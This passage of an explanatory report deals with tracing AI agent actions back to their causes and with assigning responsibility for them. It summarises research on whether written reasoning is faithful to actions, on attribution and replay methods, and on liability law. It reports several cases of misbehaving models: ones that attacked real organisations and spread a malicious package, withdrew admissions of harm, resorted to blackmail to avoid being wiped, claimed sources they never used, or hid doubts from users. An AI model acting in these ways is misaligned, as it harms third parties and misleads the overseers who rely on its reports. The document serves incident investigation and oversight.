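Reasoning made the moves more consistent with the estimated state, reducing the average gap from 0.467 to 0.268, although the estimate itself became less certain. These figures depend on the accuracy of the inferred values, which correctly predicted only 45.2% of new moves after reasoning, with four moves to choose from. In three examples, the model walked into a wall even though it correctly reported, when asked separately, that the way was blocked. This evidence doesn't depend on the inferred values, but three examples are too few to show how often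 this happens.

Okcu and colleagues cut the model's reasoning off at many points and forced it to choose a move each time, to find out when its choice stopped changing. This typically happened about halfway through the reasoning. In 753 decisions the text explicitly announced the choice, and in nearly all of them the preferred move had settled earlier, typically 523 tokens before the announcement. So when a sentence in a log seems to show an agent deciding, the decision had usually formed earlier.

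This is compatible with the file-lock result. When Okcu and colleagues paired a prompt with reasoning from another decision, the model gave a probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the move that matched the borrowed reasoning and 0.13 to 0.17 to its original move. The reasoning affected the choice, but much of its effect came early.

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, found a similar pattern with three models on mathematics, logic and science questions. They forced an answer after each sentence and recorded the model's confidence $p_i$ after sentence $i$. The sentence with the largest jump,

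$$i^* = \arg\max_i \,(p_i - p_{i-1}),$$

is the commitment boundary. Gemma 4 reached it after 13% to 23% of its reasoning on average, depending on the questions, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%. The models often went on to express doubts and recheck their work, but this hardly affected their answers.

In another test, the researchers corrupted numbers in the reasoning of gpt-oss-20b. When they changed a fifth of the numbers before the boundary, the answer stayed the same in 61% of runs, compared with 95% when they changed a fifth of those after it. When they changed half the numbers, the figures were 27% and 72%, so the later reasoning still had some effect on the answer. Okcu and colleagues also found that late text can matter if it contains something new. Adding one sentence in favour of the second-best move usually changed the model's choice, even when it had given its preferred move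 a probability of at least 95%.

How much an action depends on the written reasoning seems to vary with the task. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* describes research in which reasoning had more influence on problems that required more computation. The file-lock agent had to combine several events to work out which files it could move. The refund agent only had to copy a number from a rule into a filter, so it might well have written the same query without any reasoning.

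These findings suggest caution about self-checks in a log. If the refund agent had written "let me double-check the unit" just before its query, that would not show it had checked anything. A second lookup or a query for the delivery dates would be better evidence.

### Summaries, closing messages and later explanations

The experiments on reasoning text used models that reveal it in full. A company that rents a model from a large provider usually gets less. Anthropic's *Thinking*, the developer documentation for its Claude models, says that no setting returns the raw reasoning. Customers can get a summary written by a different model, but newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, return no reasoning text by default. OpenAI's hosted models don't offer raw reasoning either, according to its *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, which explains how to pass on the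 raw reasoning of its open-weight models. OpenAI's current guide, which recommends GPT-6.2 Astra for most reasoning work, describes the reasoning tokens as internal.

When a log contains a summary of the agent's reasoning, anything odd in it may have been introduced by the summary. If the summary of step 2 omitted the dictionary, the agent might not have mentioned it, or the summarising model might have left it out. An apparent gap between reasoning and conclusion could also come from an error in the summary. If the retailer never changed the default setting, the "thought" column of its log could be empty.

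Anthropic's system returns an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, which the customer's program has to send back when the agent continues after a tool call. The retailer can't read this copy but should store it, because without it a rerun from the middle of a log would lack the original agent's reasoning. The encryption also prevents a swap like Mouseli and Moayedi's, because Anthropic's servers ignore any text a customer writes into an empty reasoning field and use the encrypted original.

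The closing message is usually easier to get than the reasoning, but it is a worse record. In the experiments with altered tool returns, agents often expressed doubt about a result in their reasoning and then presented it to the user without a warning. A closing message can also omit obstacles. If the refund system had rejected 9 of the 412 orders and the agent had still reported that it refunded all 412 customers, only the tool returns would reveal the rejections.

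If an investigator asks an agent why it acted as it did, the answer is new text, written after the event by a model that reads the transcript much as the investigator does. The answer may contain a good suggestion, but it isn't a memory of the decision. The same is true of an apology, such as the one an agent wrote after an incident at the software company PocketOS.

### Anthropic's revised account of its incidents

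Anthropic faced these problems when it tried to explain why its models had attacked real organisations. In July 2026, its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations during security tests. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. Their reasoning regularly described the internet as simulated, so the company concluded that they had apparently attacked real targets believing these were part of the exercise.

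In September Anthropic published a longer assessment and withdrew that conclusion. It conceded that its July report had been too confident about the models' beliefs because it had relied "solely on what Claude said it believed". The new assessment describes the models as reckless in pursuing the task and biased in their reasoning, interpreting evidence in ways that justified carrying on.

In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5's task was to break into a fictional company and retrieve a secret. It uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for most Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. One of them leaked credentials, which the model used to enter a security firm's database.

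Anthropic first tested whether the model could recognise the evidence that it was on the real internet. It showed each tool return to a separate copy of Mythos 5, without the rest of the transcript, and asked whether the system behind it was real or simulated. The copies classified 79% of the returns as real. In its reasoning during the incident, the model clearly described the evidence as real for only 1% of actions, described the return as part of the simulation for 72%, and did not address the question for 27%.

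The comparison shows that the context changed how the model interpreted what it saw, but it doesn't show that the stated belief was insincere. The copies had to answer a direct question, and they had not read the prompt's claim that there was no internet access. A person who trusted that claim might also have explained away some of the evidence.

Edited transcripts gave stronger evidence against the stated explanation that the model believed it was in a simulation. Anthropic added signs that the system was real shortly before the model committed to the upload, then let the model continue. The share of runs whose reasoning acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which the model acted outside its test environment stayed at about 45%. If belief in a simulation had been the main reason for acting, weakening that belief should have reduced the attacks.

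Stronger evidence did change the model's behavior. When Anthropic added a line stating that the host was live on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by the original route, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated alternative. A reminder to stay within the scope of the task stopped it in 90% of runs when it came immediately before the model's next action, and in 40% when it came three turns earlier. Anthropic suspects that the model continued partly because it was already on that course, which readers could not learn from its arguments about simulation.

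The model's answers about possible harm varied with when and how it was asked, so an investigator who asked only once could have received either an admission or a denial. Soon after it had decided on the upload, up to 88% of its answers acknowledged a possible effect on real systems. By action 250 of 1,881, about 15% did. It also acknowledged possible harm more often when the question came as a private note that the operators wouldn't read (27%, compared with 13%). When it admitted some chance of harm and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled back in 7%.

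Anthropic also examined the model's activations with tools that translate them into words. For 44 of the 234 actions where the reasoning called the environment simulated, one tool gave a signal that the environment was real. The tool can invent content, and Anthropic treats these signals as weak evidence. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being misleading.

A second incident, involving a much larger model, supports part of the file-lock result. An internal research model broke into outside systems, then recognised the name of a real company and stopped. When Anthropic reran the model from that point, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of runs, and it never stopped when the company name was fictional. The real name probably did matter, as the transcript suggests, but the model rarely stopped even when it saw that name. Anthropic then inserted a sentence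 at the start of the model's reasoning. The model always stopped when the sentence stated that the situation was real, and never when it stated that the internet was simulated.

The assessment is also limited because Anthropic was investigating its own product, relied heavily on language models to classify the results, and could not perfectly reproduce the original conditions. Anthropic has given METR, an independent evaluator, access for a separate investigation. It still places the most trust in written reasoning and follow-up answers, because researchers have the most experience in interpreting them. Yet one of its new monitors, which reads the reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the talk of a simulation led the monitor to classify the incident as causing no real harm.

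## Tracing an action back to the text that prompted it

The refund agent's reasoning in step 2 doesn't mention the dictionary, but that is weak evidence that the dictionary had no influence. An investigator can test its influence more directly by changing what the model reads and measuring whether the filter changes. Some tests measure the probability the model assigns to the action it took, while others, which take more compute, run the agent again and count how often it takes each action.

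### Likelihood gain

A language model assigns a probability to any text that might follow its prompt. Anyone who can read those probabilities can calculate how likely the agent's action was at each point in the log. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, split a log into pieces $C_1, C_2, \ldots$, each of which is one thing the agent read or wrote. They show the pieces to the model in order and compute the log-probability of the action $a$ after each one:

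$$\psi_i = \log p(a \mid C_1, \ldots, C_i), \qquad g_i = \psi_i - \psi_{i-1}.$$

The likelihood gain $g_i$ is how much piece $i$ raised the log-probability. For the filter "delay above 10" in the refund run, the figures might look like this, using invented probabilities.

| Latest piece revealed | Probability of the filter | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| The retailer's request | 0.20 | – |
| The dictionary entry | 0.90 | log(0.90/0.20) = 1.50 |
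| The thought in step 2 | 0.99 | log(0.99/0.90) = 0.10 |

The dictionary entry receives most of the attribution, although the agent never mentioned it in step 2. The figure of 0.20 means that the model would sometimes have assumed days even without a dictionary.

The gains always add up to the total rise, here 1.60, but each piece's share depends on the order of the pieces. If the model read the thought before the dictionary entry, the thought alone might raise the probability to 0.98, which would give the thought a gain of 1.59 and the entry only 0.01. Chronological order makes more sense here, because the agent read the entry first and the thought probably resulted from it. This order is less helpful when two texts contain the same information. If the agent had read the wrong definition in two documents, the first would get nearly all the gain only because it came first.

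One remedy is the Shapley value, which averages the gain from adding each piece over every possible order. With the figures above, the entry would get 0.76 and the thought 0.84. Averaging this way is fair for two duplicate documents but misleading for a text and the thought it led to. Ten pieces also have about 3.6 million possible orders, so programs usually try only a sample of them.

### Removing one sentence at a time

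Likelihood gain identifies a piece of the log, which may be a long document. To find the important sentence in it, Qian and colleagues compute two scores for each sentence $s$, using $C$, the log up to and including that document, and $C \setminus s$, the same text without $s$.

$$\text{Drop}(s) = \log p(a \mid C) - \log p(a \mid C \setminus s)$$

$$\text{Hold}(s) = \log p(a \mid s) - \log p(a \mid C)$$

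The drop is large if the action becomes unlikely without the sentence. The hold is high if the sentence makes the action likely by itself. Qian and colleagues rank sentences by the sum of the two, in which $\log p(a \mid C)$ cancels out:

$$\text{Drop}(s) + \text{Hold}(s) = \log p(a \mid s) - \log p(a \mid C \setminus s).$$

The combined score therefore compares the sentence alone with everything except the sentence. In the refund run, removing the one-sentence dictionary entry lowers the probability of the filter from 0.90 to 0.20, a drop of 1.50. But without the retailer's rule, the entry gives the model no reason to choose the number 10. If the probability of the filter given only the entry were 0.01, the hold would be –4.50.

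$C$ stops at the document so that it excludes the model's later thought. If the investigator removed the entry but left that thought in place, the model would still read "so I select delay above 10". The probability might then fall only from 0.99 to 0.98, and the entry would seem to have had almost no influence.

Qian and colleagues tried the method on eight runs of an agent based on Llama-3.1-70B, seven of which they designed themselves. Five people marked the sentences most likely to have contributed to each action, and a sentence counted as correct only if all five marked it. The combined score ranked a correct sentence first in 94% of tests, compared with 81% for the drop alone. These figures are consistent with 15 and 13 successes out of 16, a difference of only two. The test also measures agreement with human readers, who can't see what influenced the model any better than an investigator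 can.

One of the eight runs shows why such methods are still useful. A user described a report's main findings and asked the agent to find the report and write a training manual based on it. The agent's searches found nothing, but it wrote the manual anyway and claimed to have used "alternative sources". Likelihood gain pointed to the user's request as the main influence, which suggests that the agent had elaborated on the user's description.

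Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution*, tested likelihood gain and plain removal on 1,349 runs from security benchmarks. They removed whole pieces of the log, such as a message or a tool call with its return. The table gives the percentage of runs in which each method ranked the labelled main cause first.

| Action to explain | Runs | Likelihood gain | Removal |
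|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying out the user's task | 409 | 62.1 | 37.2 |
| Unsafe action | 531 | 34.1 | 54.1 |
| Refusing an unsafe request | 409 | 15.4 | 69.7 |
| All | 1,349 | 36.9 | 53.7 |

Neither method is reliable, and the better choice depends on the action. Likelihood gain may be biased towards early text, because the first messages establish the language and setting, which makes almost any sensible action more likely. This bias would make the method more accurate when the user's original request caused the action, but less accurate in other cases.

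Both methods did worse when other steps separated the cause from the action. For actions that carried out the user's task, removal found every cause that came immediately before the action, but only 12% of the others. Later text that repeats the cause would explain this, as in the refund run, where the thought comes between the dictionary entry and the query. Some of the errors may come from the labels, since language models helped write them and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some runs have other plausible explanations. If the two methods disagree about a run, an investigator has good reason to replay it.

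### Different questions about the same action

Likelihood gain produces one ranking for the whole action, but parts of an action can have different sources. For example, the refund agent took the number 10 from the retailer's request and the unit from the dictionary. Liu and colleagues handle this by making the auditor's question part of the task, which they call query-conditioned attribution. They tested this on the 1,041 held-out questions of their benchmark, A³Bench. The table shows how often their best system and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the strongest frontier model they tested, picked the correct source for each kind of question. The examples in the table are invented.

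| Kind of question | Example | Their system (%) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which policy governed the action? | Which rule allowed this refund? | 85.9 | 54.3 |
| Where did a value come from? | Where did the agent get the number 10? | 36.5 | 67.7 |
| How did an earlier failure lead to the action? | Why did the agent send this refund order twice? | 41.6 | 22.2 |
| What led to an unsafe action? | Why did the agent send customer data to a stranger? | 94.8 | 98.8 |
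| All | | 64.5 | 60.4 |

The overall lead of four percentage points combines large differences in both directions. Anthropic has released stronger models since Sonnet 4.6, and these may do better.

The system doesn't need access to the model that acted. It uses three small open models, with two to three billion parameters each, as stand-ins. A program first writes an alternative to the action that lacks the part in question, such as a query that doesn't commit to the number 10. Each stand-in reads the log and chooses between the real action and the alternative. The program then calculates how sensitive that choice is to each word $i$ of the log, $a_i$, and gives more weight to words whose meaning is close to the question:

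$$w_i = a_i \exp(R_i/\tau).$$

$R_i$ measures similarity to the question, and $\tau$ controls how much it counts. The program adds up the scores of the words in each step and adjusts for length. If all three stand-ins rank the same step first, the system selects it. Otherwise, a slightly larger model chooses from the steps that at least one stand-in ranked in its top three. Each stand-in processes the log only a few times, whereas removal needed about 41 passes on average.

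The wording of the question matters. When Liu and colleagues kept the run and the action the same but asked about another aspect, the average score for finding the original source fell from 0.67 to 0.36. The score is 1 if a stand-in ranks the source first and 1/2 if it ranks it second.

The system does worst when asked where a value came from, because agents often repeat values. In one run, a customer service agent found a postcode in an old order and used it in two address changes. The system named the first address change, rather than the order, as the source. In 73% of its errors on such questions, it picked a later mention of the right information. In the refund run, it might name the thought in step 2, rather than the retailer's request, as the source of the number 10. Reviewers saw another plausible source for 17.6% of the benchmark's questions, but leaving these out didn't change which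 system scored best overall.

Even a correct answer describes the visible record, not the acting model's computation. In a separate test with an open acting model, some stand-ins predicted the agent's actions poorly but found the sources better than the acting model did. This makes sense if finding sources is mostly careful reading. But it also means the system might still name the dictionary entry as the source of the unit if the refund agent had ignored the dictionary and assumed days.

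### Correcting the entry and running the agent again

To find out whether the entry influenced this agent, the investigator has to rerun the same model from the prompt as it stood after step 1, with "in days" changed to "in hours". The prompt must leave out the old thought from step 2, because the agent might just follow it. The investigator then records the filter the model writes.

One rerun isn't enough, because the model's output is partly random. Suppose 18 of 20 reruns filter for delay above 240. The observed share is $\hat p = 0.9$, and a standard 95% interval for the true share, the Wilson interval, is

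$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}},$$

with $n = 20$ and $z = 1.96$. This gives about 70% to 97%. The investigator also needs a control group of reruns with the entry unchanged. If none of 20 control reruns used 240, their interval would be 0% to 16%, and the large gap between the two groups would be strong evidence that the entry influenced the filter.

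*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) shows that a replay without a control can mislead. Canale and Soulis simulated the back office of an online retailer, where agents handle refunds for late deliveries, among other tasks, and may come across an outdated refund policy. They collected 62 runs that failed consistently and asked 13 models to pick one step in each and replace the agent's action there. The score was the share of reruns that succeeded with the new action minus the share that succeeded with the original one. The best model, Grok 4.7, scored 51.3 percentage points. But when they restarted the runs at random steps and changed nothing, 27.7% of the reruns succeeded.

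In one of these runs, the agent had failed because its email to a customer was missing or incomplete. When it was restarted at its last refund with nothing changed, it succeeded in three of five reruns. An investigator who had made a useless correction at that point and rerun the agent once would probably have thought the correction worked. A single comparison can mislead in the same way when the original run succeeded. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) describes a coding agent that fixed a bug after reading a test file, but failed in a rerun where it read the documentation instead. According to the paper, one such pair doesn't establish how much the choice of what to read contributed to the fix.

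Correcting the dictionary entry shows whether accurate documentation would have prevented the error, while deleting it shows whether the agent would make the error without the entry. With the invented probabilities above, the agent would still filter for delay above 10 in about one rerun in five after the deletion.

Deletion can also reveal influences that a reader would miss. *Bridge Evidence* (Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee, 2026) studied a search agent on multi-step questions. One question asked for the political party of Hawaii's sixth governor. The agent first found a passage that named the governor, Linda Lingle, but not her party. A reader given only that passage couldn't answer the question, but the agent needed the name for its next search.

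Mukhopadhyay and colleagues deleted each document the agent had read, one at a time, and ran the rest of the search again. They compared each deletion's effect on the run with how much the document helped a separate model that saw only that document and the question. Across 23,322 cases, the two were almost unrelated (a rank correlation of –0.026). This is weaker evidence than it looks, because only 3.3% of the documents helped the separate model at all. But the researchers also found almost no relation when they replaced this measure of helpfulness with search-engine relevance scores. Investigators therefore have reason not to dismiss a text just because it seems to have little to do with the action.

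Replays can also give too much credit when a failure has two causes. In the invented run, correcting the entry and adding an approval rule might each prevent the loss when replayed separately, so each cause would look fully responsible. In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) built an artificial run that failed only if two steps both went wrong. Testing the steps separately gave them credit that added up to more than the true total of 0.91, while Shapley values gave them 0.44 and 0.45, each close to half the total.

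### Resampling the written reasoning

Researchers can also use reruns to test single sentences of the agent's reasoning. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, cut a model's reasoning just before a sentence $S$ and let the model continue 100 times, then did the same from just after $S$. A model often writes nearly the same sentence again, so they counted only the reruns in which the replacement sentence $T$ had a different meaning. The importance of $S$ is

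$$D_{KL}\big[\,p(A' \mid T \not\approx S)\;\|\;p(A)\,\big],$$

where $A$ is the final answer with the sentence and $A'$ the answer without it. The quantity $D_{KL}$ is zero if the answers have the same distribution in both sets of reruns and grows as the distributions move apart.

In 20 solutions to hard mathematics problems, sentences containing plans or doubts mattered more than sentences containing calculations. One problem asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model was heading for the wrong answer, 20, until it decided in its thirteenth sentence to convert the number to decimal first. Reruns that included this sentence were much more likely to reach the correct answer, 19. Forcing the model to answer right after the sentence would have missed its importance, because the model had not yet done the calculation. Experiments that force early answers may therefore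 place some decisions later than they occurred.

*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) applied a stricter version of this test to an apparent motive. In its scenario, an AI model reads a company's emails and learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to wipe the model that afternoon. For each of four open-weight models, the researchers took 20 runs in which the model blackmailed the executive. Some of the reasoning contained statements that look like a confession of motive, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations".

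A model may repeat an idea after it is removed from the reasoning, so Macar and colleagues kept resampling until the idea no longer appeared in the rest of the reasoning. Statements about self-preservation were the easiest to remove, usually disappearing after one to four attempts. Their importance was only about 0.001 to 0.003, which corresponds to a shift of about two to four percentage points for a yes-or-no outcome near 50%. Sentences in which the model planned the blackmail had a larger effect.

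Self-preservation may still have played a part. Removing the sentence leaves the emails about the planned wipe in the prompt, and the model may respond to that threat without writing about it. Macar and colleagues call the result a null finding and don't regard it as definitive. But the result shows that an investigator shouldn't assume the most dramatic sentence in a log is the reason for the action.

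The researchers also found that the source of an edit matters. To discourage blackmail, they inserted sentences that expressed doubt or ethical concerns, among other things. Handwritten sentences had little effect on the final decision. Sentences that the model had produced when resampled at that point had a much larger effect, and in some cases eliminated the blackmail. Handwritten edits can still work, as Anthropic found when one inserted sentence reliably stopped its research model from attacking real systems. But if a handwritten edit changes nothing, the reason may be that the sentence didn't fit the surrounding text. An edited tool return should likewise look natural, so the corrected dictionary entry should keep the original wording and change only the unit.

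Some influences are spread across many sentences. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint that a professor favoured a certain wrong answer. They chose 40 pieces of reasoning in which the model gave that answer without mentioning the hint. They then copied the beginning of each into a prompt without the hint and let the model continue. The more of the reasoning they copied, the more often the model gave the professor's answer, and the increase was usually gradual. The hint had slightly biased many steps, so a search for one false or suspicious sentence would probably have found nothing.

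### What a replay needs

A replay has to use the model version that acted, because it tests whichever model runs it. Even then, Shah notes that hosted models can give different outputs with the temperature at zero, because rounding varies slightly with how many requests the provider processes together. Some newer models don't let the customer set the temperature at all. Shah therefore measures how often an unchanged replay repeats the logged action. An open-weight model running alone on the investigator's own computer, with a fixed seed, repeated its output exactly.

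If the provider has retired the model, nobody outside the company can replay the run. A newer model may react differently to the same dictionary entry, so its behaviour is weak evidence about the old one. The small stand-in models that Liu and colleagues use can still search the log for the source of the filter, but they can't show whether the retired model depended on that source.

Closed models also limit what an investigator can change. Likelihood gain and sentence removal require the model's probabilities for a given text, which providers usually don't offer. Resampling a sentence requires the full written reasoning and a way to continue from the middle of it. Both studies of single sentences used open-weight models. An investigator can usually still replace a tool return and run the agent from that point, because the customer's own program sends the tool returns to the model.

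The data must also be the same as in the original run. Before changing anything, Canale and Soulis repeat every recorded action up to the chosen step and check that every tool return matches the original byte for byte. To do the same, the retailer would need a snapshot of its database from 3 March. Recorded returns are enough only while the agent repeats its original actions. With the corrected entry, the agent would query for delay above 240, and the log contains no return for that query.

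A replay must not have real side effects. Repeating the full refund run 20 times with the original entry would pay another 8,240 refunds, worth 329,600 euros. Shah uses simulated tools for this reason and doesn't cover real tools with side effects. To test the filter, the investigator can stop each rerun after step 2, because the query only reads data. Testing whether the agent would have questioned 412 payments requires a simulated refund system that responds like the real one.

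The number of reruns required limits how much an investigator can test. The solutions that Bogdan and colleagues studied averaged 144 sentences, so 100 reruns per sentence comes to about 14,400 for an average solution. Testing the dictionary entry takes only 40 reruns, and the retailer should do them soon after discovering the loss, while the provider still offers the same version of the model.

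## Deciding who answers for the action

Suppose the 40 reruns show that the dictionary entry led to the filter in the invented refund run. The retailer then knows why it paid 375 customers by mistake, but not who should bear the loss of 15,000 euros. Many legal systems let a payer reclaim money sent by mistake, but few companies would sue 375 customers for 40 euros each, so the retailer will look for someone else to pay.

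### Causal, moral and legal responsibility

A person is causally responsible for a loss if their conduct helped bring it about. They are morally responsible if others can fairly blame them, which usually requires that they had some control over events and could have known what their conduct might cause. They are legally responsible if a law or contract requires them to pay or exposes them to a penalty.

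A person can have one kind of responsibility for an action without having the others. An engineer who converted the "delay" column to hours on a manager's orders helped cause the loss, but may deserve no blame if they told the person who maintains the data dictionary about the change. An employer often has to pay for an employee's mistake even when the employer did nothing wrong.

The refund run has at least five candidates.

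| Candidate | Possible contribution | Evidence in the log | Evidence elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| User (the head of customer service) | Ordered the refunds without asking to see the list first | The instruction | Their training and what they knew about the agent |
| Deployer (the retailer) | Let the agent pay any number of refunds without approval | No approval required or requested | Internal policies and earlier warnings |
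| Provider (the company that sold the agent) | Built an agent that doesn't stop before 412 payments | Model version and standing instructions | Tests, manuals and the sales contract |
| Tool maker (the supplier of the refund system) | Offered no limit on bulk payments, or one that was hard to find | 412 accepted orders | The system's settings and manual |
| Keeper of the dictionary | Left the entry out of date | The entry and the date of its last edit | Job description and messages about the column |

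The user and the keeper both work for the retailer, so an outsider with a claim would normally sue the retailer. The provider may be two companies, one that trained the model and one that wrote the program around it. The agent also contributed to the loss, but it owns nothing and nobody can sue it.

### Measuring a degree of responsibility

It would be convenient to calculate each candidate's share. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, define the degree of responsibility of a cause as

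$$\frac{1}{k+1},$$

where $k$ is the smallest number of other facts that would have to change before the outcome depended on this cause. Anything that isn't a cause has a degree of 0. In an election with 11 voters where the winner gets every vote, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote could decide the result, so each voter has a degree of 1/6. If the winner gets six votes to five, each of the six has a degree of 1.

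Suppose the wrong refunds required three conditions: the false dictionary entry, an agent that didn't compare the column with the delivery dates, and a refund system that paid 412 orders without approval. Changing any one of them would have prevented the loss, so $k$ is 0 and each has a degree of 1, which means only that the loss depended on it. The degrees add up to 3, so they can't be shares of the 15,000 euros.

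Dividing the loss by three would give 5,000 euros per condition, but that figure depends on how finely someone lists the conditions. Listing the tool maker's failure to build in a limit separately from the retailer's failure to require approval would make four conditions and reduce the dictionary's share to 3,750 euros, although its keeper had done nothing different. Shapley values have the same weakness, because they also give equal shares to conditions that were each necessary.

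More carelessness can lower the degree. If a second document had contained the same false unit and the agent would have followed either one, $k$ would be 1 for each document, and each would have a degree of only 1/2.

Chockler and Halpern distinguish blame from responsibility. A person's degree of blame is the degree of responsibility they could expect to have, given what they believed before they acted. For example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, but only one rifle holds a live bullet and nobody knows which. The marksman with that rifle has responsibility 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have blame 1/10. Blame can also be calculated from what a person ought to have believed. This version suits the keeper of the dictionary, who may never have thought about agents. The log shows that the entry was two years old, but not whether anyone had told the keeper that the column had changed.

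### The responsibility gap and the nearest human

Perhaps nobody deserves blame for the 375 payments. Matthias (2004), in *The Responsibility Gap*, argues that learning machines will make such cases common. On this view, people can be responsible for a machine only if they can know how it will behave and can influence it. Neither the maker nor the operator of a learning machine can fully predict what it will do, so nobody meets this condition for some of its actions. Society must then either give up such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for part of what they do.

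The retailer could have foreseen that an agent with access to the refund system would eventually pay the wrong people, even though neither it nor the provider could have predicted that the agent would select delay above 10 on 3 March. That risk was reason enough to limit what the agent could pay without approval. Johnson (2015), in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?*, argues that a responsibility gap would result from human choices about who is responsible, not from the complexity of the technology. A company can decide before the first run who keeps the dictionary current, who sets the payment limits, and who pays if either fails.

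This reply works better for compensation than for blame, because someone can agree to pay for errors they couldn't have prevented. It also doesn't settle how to divide fault. Yao (2026) points out in *Acting with AI* that a generally foreseeable failure may establish that someone had a duty of care, but doesn't show how to allocate fault among the parties who could have foreseen it.

Duties can also fall on someone who has no real power to carry them out. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people blame the nearest human operator when an automated system fails, even though the operator barely controlled it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, though here the operator absorbs the blame and the technology is protected. Elish's cases include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of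 Air France Flight 447.

Suppose the retailer responded to its loss by having one employee approve all refunds, 3,000 a day. The log would show that employee's name beside every refund, making them the easiest person to blame for the next failure. Elsayed and Jones (2026), in *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, found a similar problem in interviews with ten practitioners and experts in AI governance. Regulators want the deployer to answer for an agent, but the practitioners said that deployers struggle to keep a human watching every agent and decision. Before blaming an approver, an investigator should check what that person saw, how long they had, and whether a refusal would have stopped the refund.

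### Logs under EU law

The EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) requires logs only for systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 12, such a system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, so that people can identify risks, monitor its operation and notice substantial modifications. Providers (Article 19) and deployers (Article 26) must keep the logs that are under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless another law, especially on data protection, provides otherwise.

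Article 12 lists minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, so the provider of another high-risk system could argue that a log complies even if it omits the text of the system's database queries. The deployer also has no duty to keep logs that only the provider controls.

The duties also haven't taken effect. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for systems in products that EU safety law already covers. The refund agent probably falls outside both groups, but an agent that decided who receives a public benefit would not.

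For such a benefits agent, the log could help an authority judge whether the deployer had met two duties in Article 26: to monitor the system, and to ensure that input data under its control is relevant. If nobody had updated a definition after the database changed, that would count against the deployer. A company that failed to keep a required log would risk a fine of up to 15 million euros or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. The person who wrongly lost the benefit would get none of that money, because the Act creates no right to compensation.

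The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault. It covers products that go on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. Only individuals can claim, and only for injury, damage to property that they don't use exclusively for work, or the loss of data that they don't use for work.

Suppose an agent deletes a family's photo archive. Under Article 9, once the family has shown that its claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, such as the log. If the manufacturer does not, the court must presume under Article 10 that the product was defective. The manufacturer can rebut the presumption, for example with evidence that a family member ordered the deletion.

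The family is in a weaker position if the log never existed than if the manufacturer withholds it, because Article 9 covers only evidence that the defendant has. Article 10 also presumes a defect if the product breaks mandatory safety rules, which under the directive's recitals includes lacking the means of logging that the law requires. But the AI Act's logging requirement covers only high-risk systems and starts in a year at the earliest. For other agents, the family could rely on a presumption for cases where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, though it would still have to show that a defect was likely.

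The invented retailer is a company and lost only money, so it can't use the directive. It would have to rely on its contracts with the provider and the tool maker, or on insurance. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* that an insurance claim requires evidence of the system's state as well as the event. Proof that 412 payments left the account isn't enough without a record of what the agent had read and was allowed to do.

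Leung and colleagues also ask whether the agent had an enforceable limit. A written instruction doesn't count as one if the agent can still carry out the forbidden action. The fuller log of the refund run is good evidence of the system's state, but it also shows that no such limit existed. If the retailer's insurance required one, the log could help the insurer refuse the claim.

### The excuse that the AI acted alone

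A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) on a much simpler record. After a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's website chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but the airline's policy didn't allow applications after travel. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot told customers. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the argument. It found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and ordered it to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

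Moffatt had kept a screenshot of the chatbot's reply, and without that or a log would have had trouble proving what it said. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, but the tribunal didn't need any, because the case depended on what the company had told a customer, not why the software produced it. The decision doesn't bind other courts, and the chatbot only gave information. Still, a court would probably have little sympathy for a retailer that made the same argument after its agent promised a customer a refund.

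A California law, AB 316, has ruled out a similar excuse since January 2026. Defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed someone may not argue in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They may still dispute causation and foreseeability or argue that others were at fault.

If AB 316 applied to the refund run, the provider couldn't escape liability by arguing that the agent had chosen the filter itself. It could still use the log to show that the retailer's dictionary had supplied the wrong unit. But AB 316 doesn't require anyone to keep a log. Without one, a claimant may be unable to prove what the AI did, and a defendant may be unable to prove that someone else was at fault.

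### When the log is missing

Yao proposes that missing logs should count against whoever controlled the logging. This is part of what Yao calls the Reasonable Agent Standard, a standard of care for the developers of agents. It has four requirements:

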